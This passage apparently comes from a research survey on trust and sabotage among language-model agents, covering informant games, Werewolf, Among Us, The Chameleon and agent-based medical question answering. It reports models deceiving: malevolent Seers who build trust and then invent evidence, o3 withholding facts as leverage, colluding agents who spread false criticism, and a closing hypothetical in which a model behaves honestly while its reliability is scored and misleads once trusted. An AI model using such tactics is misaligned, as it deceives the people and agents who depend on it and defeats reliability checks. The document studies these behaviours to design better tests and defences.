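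Yadav and colleagues then had a program do part of the job. Any shortfall should come from a failure to share when the program made all the requests, and from a failure to ask for the right facts or submit finished tasks when it answered all the requests. The table shows tasks completed as a share of the maximum.

| Model | Model does everything | Program makes requests | Program answers requests |
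|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work almost perfectly when somebody else handled the sharing, but it often refused to share facts itself. In 39% of its private notes, it wrote about withholding facts or using them as leverage, although the game had no trading. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did so. Paying o3 a tenth of a task's value for each fact it shared nearly tripled its output, which also suggests that it had been withholding facts it was able to share.

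The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. When it played normally, it answered 95% of requests truthfully, but its output fell from 50% to 17% once the program made the requests. It may have had trouble handling the much larger number of requests, so the low figure does not prove that it was unwilling to share.

The earlier benchmark calculation assumed that honest informants speak 90% of the time and saboteurs half the time, so one silence lowered an informant's reputation from 0.5 to 0.17. In normal play, however, o3 answered only 60% of requests truthfully, despite its instructions. If honest informants speak that rarely, one silence lowers the reputation only to 0.44, and a receiver who treats it as a sign of sabotage is too suspicious. The designer therefore needs to measure how often the "honest" informant speaks before judging how receivers react to its silence.

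Groups can also fail to pool what they know when every member is willing to share. Social psychologists study this with *hidden-profile* tasks. For example, three managers must choose between two job candidates. All of them know four strengths of candidate B. Candidate A has six strengths, but each manager knows a different two. Each manager therefore prefers B, although together they know enough to see that A is better. Groups in such experiments often choose wrongly because they spend their discussion on what everybody already knows. If a designer divides clues about the informant among the receivers, the group may miss a saboteur for the same reason, even if no receiver trusted the informant too much given the clues she had.

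### Following the majority

Discussion can also make a group too confident. Huang and colleagues define conformity as giving the majority's opinion more weight than one's own evidence justifies. In one of their simulations, some agents collected news quickly from popular outlets and others checked it slowly against specialist sources. Another agent read their findings and decided whether a popular but false story was true. Huang and colleagues report that in repeated discussions like this, majorities tended to prevail even when the agent in charge had begun with the opposite view. When one agent was marked as an authority, later agents gave up plans that met the required standards and adopted the authority's plan.

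The same habit could produce over-trust in the five-receiver game if the receivers talk before they choose. Suppose the informant says "north", and the report is 60% likely to be true. Four receivers then say they think north is good. They have no evidence except the report, so their agreement adds nothing, and the fifth receiver should still be 60% sure. If she treats the informant and the four others as five independent sources, each 60% reliable, she will be 88% sure. With a trust threshold of 0.75, she would travel when she should stay home.

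But the others' statements give her useful information about where they will go. If the trip needs three travellers, she has good reason to be more willing to go north once four others favour it. This makes conformity hard to recognise in a coordination game. The link that Liu and colleagues found between earlier stag reports and later stag choices could be conformity or good judgement about whether enough players would join.

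A designer can tell the two apart by running some games in which one traveller is enough, because the others' plans should then not affect a receiver's choice. If the receiver still becomes more willing to travel after four people repeat the informant's claim, she is treating repetition as evidence. Asking each receiver privately, before and after the discussion, how likely the report is to be true would show this more directly.

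### What an informant game would add

The experiments each contain some parts of an informant game:

| Experiment | Speaker knows a fact the listeners need | Speaker gains by misleading | Reward depends on acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt with broken promises | No | No | Yes |
| Stag hunt with inverted actions | No | No | Yes |
| Trivia teams | Often | Yes | No |
| Exploring drones | Yes | Yes | No |
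| Free sharing of facts | Yes | No | No |

In both stag hunts, the messages are about what players will do or have done, so a false message doesn't mislead the listener about the outside world. The trivia assistant and the informed drone can gain by misleading their listeners, but each listener can use the information separately. Players in these experiments are not told how likely a speaker is to be dishonest, so their choices can be compared with the choices that would have earned the highest payoff, but not with odds the players knew.

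The stag hunt with inverted actions would need the fewest changes to become an informant game, because it already has suitable payoffs and records every choice. A designer would add an informant who knows which of two sites is good, give it a reason to help or to mislead, and announce the prior. The simulator would carry out the receivers' choices as made, so only the informant's message could be false.

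The same group should then play with an honest informant under two conditions. In one, the receivers know that the informant is honest. In the other, they know only that 70% of informants are. Suppose the group reaches the good site in 90% of games under the first condition and 60% under the second. The 10% of failures under the first condition come from poor coordination or errors, since the receivers had no reason to doubt the message. The additional 30 percentage points of failures under the second result from suspicion, because the informant was honest in both conditions and only the receivers' doubts differed.

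## Games in which the informed player hides a role

Receivers in a bare coordination game hear a message and choose, while players in a hidden-role game such as Werewolf can also question the speaker, compare stories, accuse one another and try to win over the rest of the group. Hidden-role games are therefore useful for studying how a saboteur wins the group's trust in conversation, or how an honest informant loses it. However, the right level of trust is much harder to calculate in these games.

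In a game of Werewolf with two Werewolves, either of them may falsely claim to be the Seer, the one villager who can learn other players' roles. If the real Seer comes forward 80% of the time and each Werewolf makes the claim 10% of the time, independently, a lone claimant is the real Seer in 95% of cases. If each of the three makes the claim 30% of the time, the figure is 33%. The rules do not determine how often players make the claim, so the same claim can deserve strong belief or very little. An experimenter can run many games and measure how often such claims are true, but that rate may no longer apply once a different model joins.

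The trust threshold is also unclear in Werewolf, because the harm from voting out an innocent player depends on how the rest of the game would have gone. In the five-receiver game, each traveller on a wasted trip loses the safe payoff. A receiver who goes to the good site alone loses it too, whereas a player who votes alone against a Werewolf loses very little. A hidden-role game therefore shows less about whether the receivers rely on each other, and the five-receiver game is better for measuring how much a group over-trusts.

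### A Seer who works for the Werewolves

Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) come closest to an informant game in *Even More Deception*, where they changed the Seer's goal without telling the other players. Their eight-player Werewolf games had four plain Villagers, a Seer, a Doctor and two Werewolves. Each night the Werewolves chose a victim, the Seer learned one player's role, and the Doctor protected one player. Each day the survivors talked for up to eight turns and then voted in secret. A strict majority could exile one player, whose role stayed hidden. The village won by getting rid of both Werewolves, and the Werewolves won once they made up half the surviving players.

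In each game, at most one player had an altered goal. A benevolent player wanted its own side to win, an individualistic one wanted only to survive, and a malevolent one wanted its own side to lose. A malevolent Seer therefore has the information the village needs but wants the village to lose. The researchers ran 30 games for each combination of role, goal and model, and every player in a game was a copy of the same model.

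When everyone was benevolent, the village won about 71% of games on average. A malevolent player on the village's side lowered that rate for every model. The table gives the *p*-value for each drop, which is the chance of a difference at least that large if the player's goal had no effect. Each condition had 30 games, so a smaller *p*-value generally means a larger drop.

| Model | Malevolent Villager | Malevolent Seer |
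|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.009 | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.035 | 0.0002 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0002 | 0.021 |

With Qwen, a malevolent Villager cut the village's win rate from 70% to 33%. The largest drop for a malevolent Seer was 57 percentage points, which must also be Qwen's, because a drop of that size in 30 games would give a *p*-value below 0.0001. Fauchard and colleagues conclude that the Seer's information increases the damage. The results for Qwen, GPT-5 mini and Llama are consistent with this, but with Gemma the plain Villager seems to have done more harm. Fauchard and colleagues did not test the difference between the two roles directly, and 30 games per condition are too few to settle which does more harm.

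A Seer who cared only about surviving had no statistically reliable effect with any model. A selfish Doctor was more harmful. Qwen's Doctor protected itself 38% of the time when individualistic and 6% when benevolent, and the village's win rate was significantly lower with the individualistic Doctor.

In the private reasoning that the researchers read, malevolent Seers first built trust with genuine investigations and then invented evidence against innocent players, much like the patient deceivers in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment. Benevolent Seers reported whom they had checked in about 44% of their statements, compared with 38% for malevolent Seers and 31% for individualistic ones. These figures come from searches for typical phrases, so they are better for comparing Seers with different goals than as exact rates.

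The other players hardly noticed, and votes against the malevolent players did not change markedly even though those players' own votes did. Twice a day, the researchers also asked each player whether anyone was a "Rogue", a player whose real goal differed from its role's, and the loyal players answered "none" more than 90% of the time.

The answer "none" is weaker evidence than it looks that a player failed to suspect a Rogue. If the three goals were equally common, two-thirds of games would contain a Rogue. A loyal player with no clues should then think there is a 36% chance that nobody is a Rogue and a 9% chance that each of the seven others is the Rogue. "None" is the best single answer even though a Rogue is probably present. Asking for a probability for each player would have shown whether suspicion was rising.

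The players had good reason to believe a Seer, because they knew that the Seer belonged to the village and had no reason to expect otherwise. The village's defeat therefore doesn't prove over-trust either. To test for over-trust, a designer could announce that one Seer in three works for the Werewolves. In the earlier example, where a lone claimant is the real Seer 95% of the time, the chance that the claimant is both the Seer and honest would then be about 63%, if both kinds of Seer come forward equally often. Players who still treated the claim as near-certain would be trusting it too much.

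### When players doubt an honest Seer

Players can also distrust an honest informant, such as the Seer in Werewolf. In 100 games between language models, *WOLF* (2025) reports that players suspected the Seer slightly more than they suspected the Werewolves (55.1% against 53.3% on average). They suspected plain Villagers less, at 48% to 50%. Suspicion of the Seer averaged 57.2% before it revealed what it knew and 48.5% afterwards.

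The Seer had given some cause for this apparent under-trust. A Seer who speaks up becomes an obvious target for the Werewolves, so it has reason to hide its role at first. In *WOLF*, speakers labelled their own statements honest or deceptive, and Seers labelled 45 of their 61 statements deceptive, nearly the same share as Werewolves. The honest informant in the five-receiver game has no reason to conceal anything. A designer who wants the two types to differ only in motive should therefore let an honest informant in a hidden-role game speak without being killed for it.

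An informal trial of Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf, suggests another reason why honest players may fail to work together. Almost every character in the game has private information or a special power. Human players often come to trust a few chosen allies by the end, but in a few dozen games between older Claude models (3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4), the good players never did. They planned mostly for themselves and cooperated little beyond asking others to support their votes.

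Suspicion alone may not explain the apparent under-trust, because the evil players cooperated poorly even though they knew who their teammates were. The leader of the evil team learns three good roles that nobody holds, which make safe disguises, but it did not pass them on until the prompt recommended doing so. An evil spy who knew every player's role kept the information in its notes. Some of the apparent under-trust may therefore have been a failure to think of sharing. A designer can check for this by including games in which all the players know they are on the same side.

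The trial also included a case of over-trust. A player whom the game had proved to be good invented a rule about when certain characters receive true information. Three good teammates repeated the rule and cited it as evidence when they voted. They had good reason to trust her motives, but no reason to assume she had the rules right, which they could have checked in their own prompts. Her target happened to be the evil leader, so the good team won. These are one observer's impressions of a few games, and they don't show how often either mistake occurs.

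### Whether models deceive better than they detect

A saboteur's success depends on both its skill at lying and the listeners' skill at detecting lies. Curvo (2025), in *The Traitors*, tried to compare the two with ten players, three of them traitors. The traitors knew everyone's role. The other seven, called the faithful, knew only how many traitors there were. Each night the traitors agreed in private on a victim. Each day the survivors talked and voted somebody out, and the game then revealed that player's role. The traitors won once there were at least as many traitors as faithful.

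Curvo ran ten games with each of three models, using copies of the same model in every seat:

| Model | Traitors who survived | Faithful votes that named a traitor | Faithful who survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 56% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 55% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 10% | 40% |

GPT-4o's faithful players did much worse than chance. At the first vote, after one night's killing, three of a player's eight companions are traitors, so a random vote names a traitor 37.5% of the time. The faithful scored 10%, so they must have been voting against each other. Their higher survival rate is not a sign of success either, because if all three traitors survive, the game ends with three of the seven faithful alive (43%), whereas more of the faithful die in a longer game.

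Curvo suggests that the ability to deceive may grow faster than the ability to detect deception. The experiment cannot establish this, because GPT-4o's traitors played only against GPT-4o's faithful, and either persuasive traitors or gullible faithful would produce these figures. Curvo calls the findings preliminary, and all three models date from 2024.

Later studies mostly point the other way. In *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust*, Bauer (2025) had models play Secret Hitler, in which a liberal majority faces a secret team of fascists and small elected governments choose policies in private. Models playing fascists often revealed their role, and their games were about 40% shorter than human ones. The models were not good judges either. Llama 3.1 70B matched expert human players' votes in 59.7% of cases, compared with 86.7% for a simple rule-based program.

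The largest study is AmongUs-X, which Mirakhor (2026) describes in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*. It covers 21 models from seven families and 8,718 games of Among Us. In this game, crewmates move around a spaceship doing tasks while one or two impostors try to kill them. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting every impostor. The impostors win by killing enough crewmates or surviving until time runs out.

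At each meeting, Mirakhor asked every living player how likely each of the others was to be an impostor, before anyone spoke and again just before the vote. The detection score is 1 minus the average squared gap between these probabilities and the truth. The deception score is the average fall in crewmates' suspicion of an impostor over the meeting. For example, if suspicion rises from 30% to 42%, the score is −0.12.

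These are some of the results when copies of one model filled every seat:

| Model | Crewmates won | Detection score | Impostors won | Deception score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87% | 0.857 | 13% | −0.112 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84% | 0.854 | 16% | −0.167 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 0.824 | 37% | −0.020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40% | 0.761 | 60% | −0.023 |

All 21 models had a negative deception score, meaning that on average their impostors left a meeting under more suspicion than when it began. Llama 3.2 3B's impostors still won most of their games, which they could do without persuading anybody, by killing quickly or staying out of sight until time ran out. Results also depended heavily on the number of impostors, with four crewmates winning about 94% of games against one impostor and 46% against two.

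Mirakhor then had different models play against each other. A model's win rate as a crewmate correlated strongly with its detection score (0.81), but its win rate as an impostor correlated only weakly with its deception score (0.22). Impostor win rate correlated more strongly with a combined measure of kills and survival (0.47), which is unsurprising, since impostors win by killing and surviving. Ratings from two more sophisticated systems were also only weakly related to deception, because those systems too used only wins and losses. Ranking saboteurs by how often the group failed would likewise be a poor measure of how well they deceived it.

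The results do not show that the models' lies failed, because crewmates also share honest evidence at a meeting, which may raise suspicion of an impostor however well it lies. If suspicion rose from 30% to 42% with the lie but would have risen to 60% without it, the lie kept suspicion 18 percentage points lower, but the score would still be −0.12. Measuring the lie's effect requires a comparison with matched meetings in which the impostor stays silent.

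The simulator also affected both deception and detection. It gave impostors a menu of ready-made lies and checked each statement before the others heard it, rejecting any that gave the speaker away or described things the speaker could not have seen. With this check, 55% of impostors' statements contained a false alibi, compared with 18% without it. The simulator also compared claims about locations with its own records and alerted listeners when it detected a lie. This may have improved detection and reduced deception for reasons that have little to do with the models.

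Even with that help, the models were poor at detection when there were two impostors. They averaged 0.749 in games with four crewmates and two impostors, while a player who gives every companion a 50% chance of being an impostor always scores 0.75. In games with a single impostor, the averages were 0.87 and 0.88, and only these results fit Mirakhor's claim that detection is solved.

Among the open-weight models, detection improved with model size but deception did not, the opposite of what Curvo suggested. The balance between the two skills probably depends at least as much on the rules and what listeners can check as on how capable the models are. The most useful part of AmongUs-X for an informant game is its method of asking for beliefs before and after the message, which can distinguish a group that the informant persuaded from one that failed for another reason.

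### Telling a saboteur too much

Free conversation also creates the opposite danger, that players will give information to somebody who will use it against them. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2026) studies this with the party game The Chameleon. All players see a list of possible secret words, and everyone except the chameleon knows which one is correct. Each player says one related word, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. If they catch the chameleon, it gets one guess at the secret word. The others win only if they catch it and it guesses wrong.

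Each player who knows the secret word has to show the others that she knows it without giving it away to the chameleon. Suppose there are *N* players and *K* possible words. If the informed players answer in the same way whatever the word is, the chameleon can imitate them perfectly. They then catch it by luck with probability 1/*N*, and it guesses the word wrong with probability (*K* − 1)/*K*. With four players and 16 words, the informed players win 15/64 of the time, or about 23%.

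Slightly more revealing answers help only a little. Let *a* be the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the answers given for any two secret words. Karabag and colleagues prove that a chameleon who knows the others' strategy can hold their chance of winning to at most

1/*N* + ((*N* − 1)/*N*²) × √((*K* − 1)*a*/*K*)

With four players, 16 words and *a* = 0.1, this is 31%.

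Very revealing answers fail for the opposite reason, because the chameleon can work out the word even after the others catch it. Let *b* measure how little the answers for different words overlap, from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they never coincide. When *b* is at least 1, the players' chance of winning is at most

6(*K* − 1) × ((2 − *b*)/*b*)<sup>(*N* − 1)*b*/(2*b* − 2)</sup>

With four players and 16 words, the limit is about 5% at *b* = 1.8 but 64% at *b* = 1.5. The formulas therefore rule out success at the two extremes but allow a good strategy in between.

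The models did not find one. Karabag and colleagues ran 100 four-player games with each model, always with GPT-5 as the chameleon:

| Model of the other three players | Caught the chameleon | Chameleon then guessed the word | Group won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 93% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 98% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 83% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 82% | 5% |
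| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 91% | 2% |

Every group won less than 23% of the time, the rate it could have had by giving uninformative answers. GPT-5 was the best at catching the chameleon but never won, because its answers always revealed the word to the chameleon. A chameleon guessing blindly would have been right only 6% of the time.

The mistake here is to trust a listener wrongly, and it does not come from misjudging anyone's type. Every answer is public, so a player can be certain that the chameleon will hear it. When an informant game allows free conversation, a receiver can make a similar mistake while questioning the informant. If she mentions that she can check reports about the south site, a saboteur knows to lie about the north one. The log should therefore record what the receivers disclosed before the informant gave its advice.

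### Whether announcing a traitor hides over-trust

Players of all these games know that somebody is lying to them. Colleagues on an ordinary project usually have no such warning, so a group could look suitably wary in the game and still trust a saboteur in their real work. Gemma 4 12B's failure to think of malice unprompted and the effect of a warning on GPT-6 Luna both support this objection.

The warning does make findings of over-trust more convincing, because players who rely too much on a saboteur after learning that one is present are unlikely to be more careful without the warning. But good judgement in Werewolf is weak evidence of good judgement elsewhere, and honest Seers in *WOLF* may have met more suspicion than honest informants would in ordinary work.

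The reply also assumes that a warning makes players more careful about everyone. In the games that Fauchard and colleagues ran, the warning covered only the Werewolves. Players watching for Werewolves may have relaxed once they believed that somebody was the Seer, so the warning could have increased their trust in a malevolent Seer.

A designer can measure how announcing hidden roles affects trust by changing only the announcement. One set of groups learns the exact share of saboteurs, another learns only that saboteurs are possible, and a third hears nothing about hidden motives and receives the same choices as an ordinary task, such as picking a supplier. All three sets get the same mixture of honest informants and saboteurs. If groups follow 20% of false reports when they know the odds and 50% when nobody has mentioned motives, a test that always announces the traitor would understate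 misplaced reliance by 30 percentage points. The third set's choices need a separate benchmark, based on how common those groups thought saboteurs were. The designer should ask them about this only after they have chosen, because the question would warn them.

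## Reducing over-trust without losing honest advice

A remedy for over-trust works if the group earns more across the whole pool of informants, honest ones included. A lower follow rate is no evidence that it works, because a group can avoid all losses to saboteurs by never following anyone.

Suppose 60% of informants are honest, saboteurs always lie, and the payoffs are 4 for a successful trip, 0 for a failed one and 2 for staying at home. For now, treat the group as a single player. If it follows every report, it earns 4 with an honest informant and 0 with a saboteur, or 2.4 on average. A warning that makes it refuse half of all reports, true and false alike, halves the number of successful deceptions. But earnings fall from 4 to 3 with an honest informant and rise from 0 to 1 with a saboteur, so the average drops to 2.2. The warning that Basta and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna had a similar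 but milder effect, making the model concede less to everyone.

If a remedy costs the group *h* with an honest informant and gains it *s* with a saboteur, it pays only when the prior is below

*s*/(*h* + *s*)

The warning raises the group's earnings only when the prior probability that the informant is honest is below 1/2. This is also the trust threshold, so indiscriminate caution helps only a group that should have stayed at home anyway. To raise earnings at a higher prior, a remedy has to help the group tell true reports from false ones. A designer should therefore report earnings separately for each type of informant.

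### More informants

The group might listen to several informants, each independently honest with probability 0.6. With two, both tell the truth 36% of the time, both lie 16%, and they disagree 48%. When they agree, the group does what it would have done after hearing only the first. When they disagree, the two sites are equally likely to be good, so a trip is worth 2, the same as staying home. The average is 4 × 0.36 + 2 × 0.48 = 2.4, the same as with one informant.

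The result would differ if staying at home earned 2.5. A group with one informant would then stay at home. A group with two could earn 2.64 by traveling when the informants agreed, since their report would then be 69% likely to be true, and staying at home otherwise.

With three informants and home again paying 2, the group can follow the majority, which is right 64.8% of the time and earns the group about 2.59. With five informants, the group earns 2.73. These gains are modest and require most of the pool to be honest. If only 40% are honest, following the majority of three earns 1.41, less than the 1.6 from following one informant.

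If all the informants share one type, they always agree, and they are right 60% of the time however many there are. Adding informants leaves the group's earnings at 2.4 but may raise its confidence. Receivers who think three such informants are independent will think a unanimous report is 77% likely to be true. If staying home earns 3, the trust threshold is 0.75, so these receivers will travel and earn 2.4 instead of 3. Three copies of one language model, or three agents that read the same false document, could mislead a group in this way.

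Everybody must also hear the same reports. Suppose each of the five receivers follows her own private informant, and a trip needs three travellers. A receiver then earns 4 only if her own informant is right and at least two of the other four are too, which happens 49% of the time. She earns 1.97 on average, slightly less than she would by staying home. If everyone heard all five informants, she would average 2.73.

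### Making informants contradict each other

A second informant can also deter lies, because the first risks being contradicted. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) models two experts with the same, known preferences. The experts first publicly choose what kind of test to run on the unknown state. Each then privately sees a result and sends a message, which need not be truthful.

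If both experts choose the same test, they see the same result, so their reports conflict if one of them lies. The decision maker cannot tell who lied, so they need a response that leaves both experts worse off than the truth would have, whatever the result was. Atakan and colleagues prove that such a response always exists for the test the experts would most like to run if they could commit to honesty. Truthful reporting is then an equilibrium, even where a lone expert would lie.

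In their example, the decision maker starts 45% sure of one state, and the test moves this to either 30% or 60%. Whichever result occurs, the experts would rather she believed the other result. She believes their messages if they match, but if they conflict she acts as if the probability were 40%, and the experts like that action less than the one she would have taken had they all told the truth.

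This depends on strong assumptions. The experts' information must be perfectly correlated, and the equilibrium rules out only a lie by one expert acting alone. In this example, two experts who want the same thing would gain by agreeing on a false story beforehand. There is also still an equilibrium in which the decision maker ignores both experts. The experts may prefer a test that reveals little, and in the example they would not truthfully report the result of a fully informative one.

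The order of speaking matters too. Atakan and colleagues cite two results by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan on experts who know the state perfectly. Full honesty can be an equilibrium if the experts speak simultaneously, but not if they speak in turn. A designer should therefore collect all the reports before any informant sees another's.

A saboteur is a more serious problem for the argument. Suppose the group stays at home whenever its two informants disagree. A saboteur paired with an honest informant will contradict the honest report to keep everyone at home, because telling the truth would send the group to the good site, the outcome the saboteur likes least. The group avoids the bad site, but it earns 2 instead of the 4 it would have earned with the honest informant alone.

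Cross-checking works better on an informant that wants the group to travel. Suppose an informant earns 2 if the group goes north and 1 if it goes south. When south is good and the other informant says so, a lie keeps the group at home, and the lying informant earns nothing instead of 1. Cross-checking therefore suits a pool of biased informants but can backfire in a pool of saboteurs.

### Checking the claim

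A check that reveals the good site lets each member of the group earn 4 for certain. Following the informant earns 2.4 at a prior of 0.6, so the check is worth up to 1.6 per member. A check that is right only 80% of the time, regardless of the informant's type, is worth up to 0.8 per member. Five receivers who share one perfect check can together pay up to 8 for it, but they must all see the result, because a receiver who learns the truth alone has nobody to travel with.

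A perfect check is worth less as the prior probability that an informant is honest rises, and at a prior of 0.9 it is worth only 0.4. A group that believes 90% of its informants are honest, when only 60% are, will refuse a check priced at 1 and lose 0.6 per member on average. A group that believes 60% are honest, when 90% are, will buy the check and lose the same amount. The price a group will pay for a check therefore also measures its trust.

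Outside the laboratory, a check often means going back to the original sources. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a group of language-model agents answer multiple-choice medical questions. They divided patients' records among the agents, so that one might hold the lab results and another the scans, and showed all of them a shared summary. The researchers gave one agent fabricated evidence for a wrong answer and added misleading facts supporting the same answer to the summary.

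These are GPT-4o's results on 587 questions that it could not answer correctly from the original summary alone:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Complete, true record in one place | 91.0% |
| True evidence divided among the agents | 79.7% |
| One misleading agent | 71.4% |
| One misleading agent and a corrupted summary | 62.7% |
| The same, with ReGround | 66.1% |

The researchers' remedy, ReGround, sets the summary aside and looks for pairs of agents whose evidence conflicts. The other agents supply evidence for or against each claim, and the less supported agent in each pair becomes a suspect. ReGround then chooses the most likely culprit and splits the summary into single facts. It keeps only the facts that the trusted agents' evidence supports and answers from those facts.

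In this test, ReGround raised the rate of identifying the misleading agent from 14% to 55% and the shared record's accuracy score from 29% to 73%, but the share of correct answers rose by only 3.4 percentage points. Across seven models and three sets of questions, ordinary discussion identified the misleading agent 14.3% of the time. Guessing would have done about as well, since a typical case had five to eight agents.

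A correct answer could also hide a false belief. Wan and colleagues took 100 cases in which the group had answered correctly but misleading facts remained in its record, and asked for a broader clinical plan. In 43, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the true record. In a repeated informant game, a group could likewise win a round by luck and carry a false claim into the next, so a designer should ask about beliefs even after a success.

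The comparison between ReGround and ordinary discussion always includes at least one misleading agent, so it does not show whether ReGround hurts performance when everyone is honest. There are two reasons to expect that it would. In its main form, the method has to name one misleading agent, so in an honest group it would accuse an innocent one. It also deletes facts that no trusted agent can support, and some true facts have only one source. An informant is by definition the only source of some facts, so receivers who demanded corroboration of everything the informant told them would never travel.

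A result from Wan and colleagues, who varied when the agents saw the summary, comes closer to passing the test. Seeing it before the discussion helped little when it was reliable and consistently hurt when it was corrupted, so delaying it protected the group from bad information while losing little of the benefit of good information. In an informant game, receivers with some evidence of their own could write down their views before hearing the informant. The five receivers in the basic game have no such evidence, so the delay would not help them.

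### Reputation and gossip

A group that learns the outcome of a round can warn the next group. Suppose one group follows an informant at a prior of 0.6 and then truthfully reports what happened. The next group can travel if the informant proved honest and stay at home if it was exposed as a saboteur, which raises the group's average payoff from 2.4 to 3.2. This assumes that the saboteur lies to the first group. If the second group has much more at stake, a saboteur that knows the first group will report may tell that group the truth.

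In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a system called ALIGN to test gossip among self-interested language-model agents. In its main game, the agents meet in pairs, and one of them can give up an amount *c* so that the other gains a larger amount *b*. No pair meets twice, so agents can't directly repay a favour or punish a refusal. After each meeting, the recipient sends the whole community a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

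Donors become recipients in the next round. A donor who refuses saves *c* now but may lose *b* in the next round, once the others have heard that she refused. If she values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *γ* of the same payoff today, giving can be worthwhile when *γb* is at least *c*. This requires a game with no known end, and even then there can be an equilibrium in which nobody ever gives.

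Without gossip, six of the eight models never gave, while GPT-4o mini gave 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With ALIGN, the rates ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode.

Zhu and colleagues then added agents designed to cause trouble. In the first test, one agent always refused to give and never gossiped. The ordinary agents gave to it less often as its record of refusals grew. In the second, two colluding agents always refused to give, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders, partly because they compared the gossip with their own experience.

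The ordinary agents could earn more than the colluders and still lose a great deal because of false criticism. A comparison with a community free of colluders would show how much. In an informant game, each time an honest informant is wrongly condemned in gossip, the next group earns 2 less per member, the difference between a successful trip and staying at home. Recipients in the donation game also know for certain whether the donor gave, whereas receivers in an informant game have to learn the outcome first.

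Even then, an outcome may not expose a lie. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2021) had people play a project manager or an investor. The manager looked at three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and reported the number of stars to the investor. If the investor put money in, one of the three cards was drawn at random, and the project succeeded if it had a star. Both players saw that card, but the investor never saw the other two.

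A manager with no stars who announces three is always caught, because the drawn card will be blank, and one with two stars who announces three is caught a third of the time. But a single draw can never catch a manager who announces two when there are none or one, since a starred card and a blank card are both consistent with two stars.

When managers had a new partner each round, up to 97% of those who lied told detectable lies. When pairs stayed together, investors often refused to invest again with a manager they had caught lying, and the most easily detected lies almost disappeared. But reputation had no discernible effect on how often managers told deniable lies.

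Deniable lies can do real damage. Suppose a manager announces "two" whenever there are two stars or fewer. The project then succeeds 43% of the time after that announcement, compared with 67% if the manager is honest. The investor will find the dishonesty hard to notice, because the dishonest manager can expect about four successes in ten such rounds, and an honest one would have four or fewer about 8% of the time.

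The investors still earned more with the managers' messages than in a version without them, because some were informative, so refusing to listen would have been the wrong remedy for over-trust. However, they earned far less than if they had seen all the cards.

The two-site game makes reputation look more effective than it is, because announcing the good site exposes every lie. A fairer test could let honest informants make mistakes or make the site's payoff uncertain. Designers should also check whether honest informants tell the truth, since in Morris's model good advisers may lie to protect their reputations.

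### Restricting talk

To keep receivers from treating repetition as evidence, a designer can collect their judgements before they influence each other.

*DarkForest* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that answer the same question. Three models answer separately, and a program groups identical answers. The program scores each answer by how reliable its supporters have been on questions with known answers, both individually and as that particular combination. It adjusts the scores for the models' stated confidence and for their tendency to agree with each other. Another language model call then receives a short summary of the scores and gives the final answer, but the program overrules it if the scores strongly favour a different one.

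A minority answer can therefore win. Suppose two models that are each right half the time answer "north", and a third that is right 90% of the time answers "south". On past questions, answers backed by exactly that pair were right 40% of the time, and answers backed by the third model alone were right 80% of the time. Leaving aside the other adjustments, "north" scores 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.4 and "south" scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

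On 500 mathematics problems, with three small models, DarkForest was right 76.8% of the time. A debate in which the models read and revised each other's answers was right 57.4% of the time, and a simple vote without discussion was right 71.8% of the time. Most of the advantage over debate came from keeping the answers independent, and the rest came mainly from weighting the models by reliability.

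Methods that exchange more information did slightly better on two other benchmarks. The best of them solved 86% of the programming problems, against 84% for DarkForest, and a round-table discussion answered 69% of the legal questions, against 68%. Li and colleagues suggest that sharing detail may help with code, but the programming test had only 50 problems, so the two-point gap is a single problem.

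They also tested whether the final model should see the short summary or the other models' full responses. On hard science questions, it was right 40.00% of the time with the summary and 36.67% with the full responses. Neither percentage is possible with the 198 questions in their main test, so the sample was probably smaller. The difference could be as little as one question in 30.

Restricting talk reduces accuracy more when each member knows something different. All of DarkForest's models receive the whole question, whereas each agent in the medical tests by Wan and colleagues had only part of the record. On questions that needed private evidence, GPT-4o agents were right 8% of the time when they voted, compared with 63% after ordinary discussion. The corrupted summary and the choice of questions made voting look especially bad, but even on questions GPT-4o could answer from the original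 summary, voting reached only 23%, compared with 67% for discussion.

Li and colleagues did not include a model that was trying to mislead the others. Such a model could answer honestly while the program measured its reliability, then mislead the others once its answers carried more weight, much like the patient deceivers in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment.

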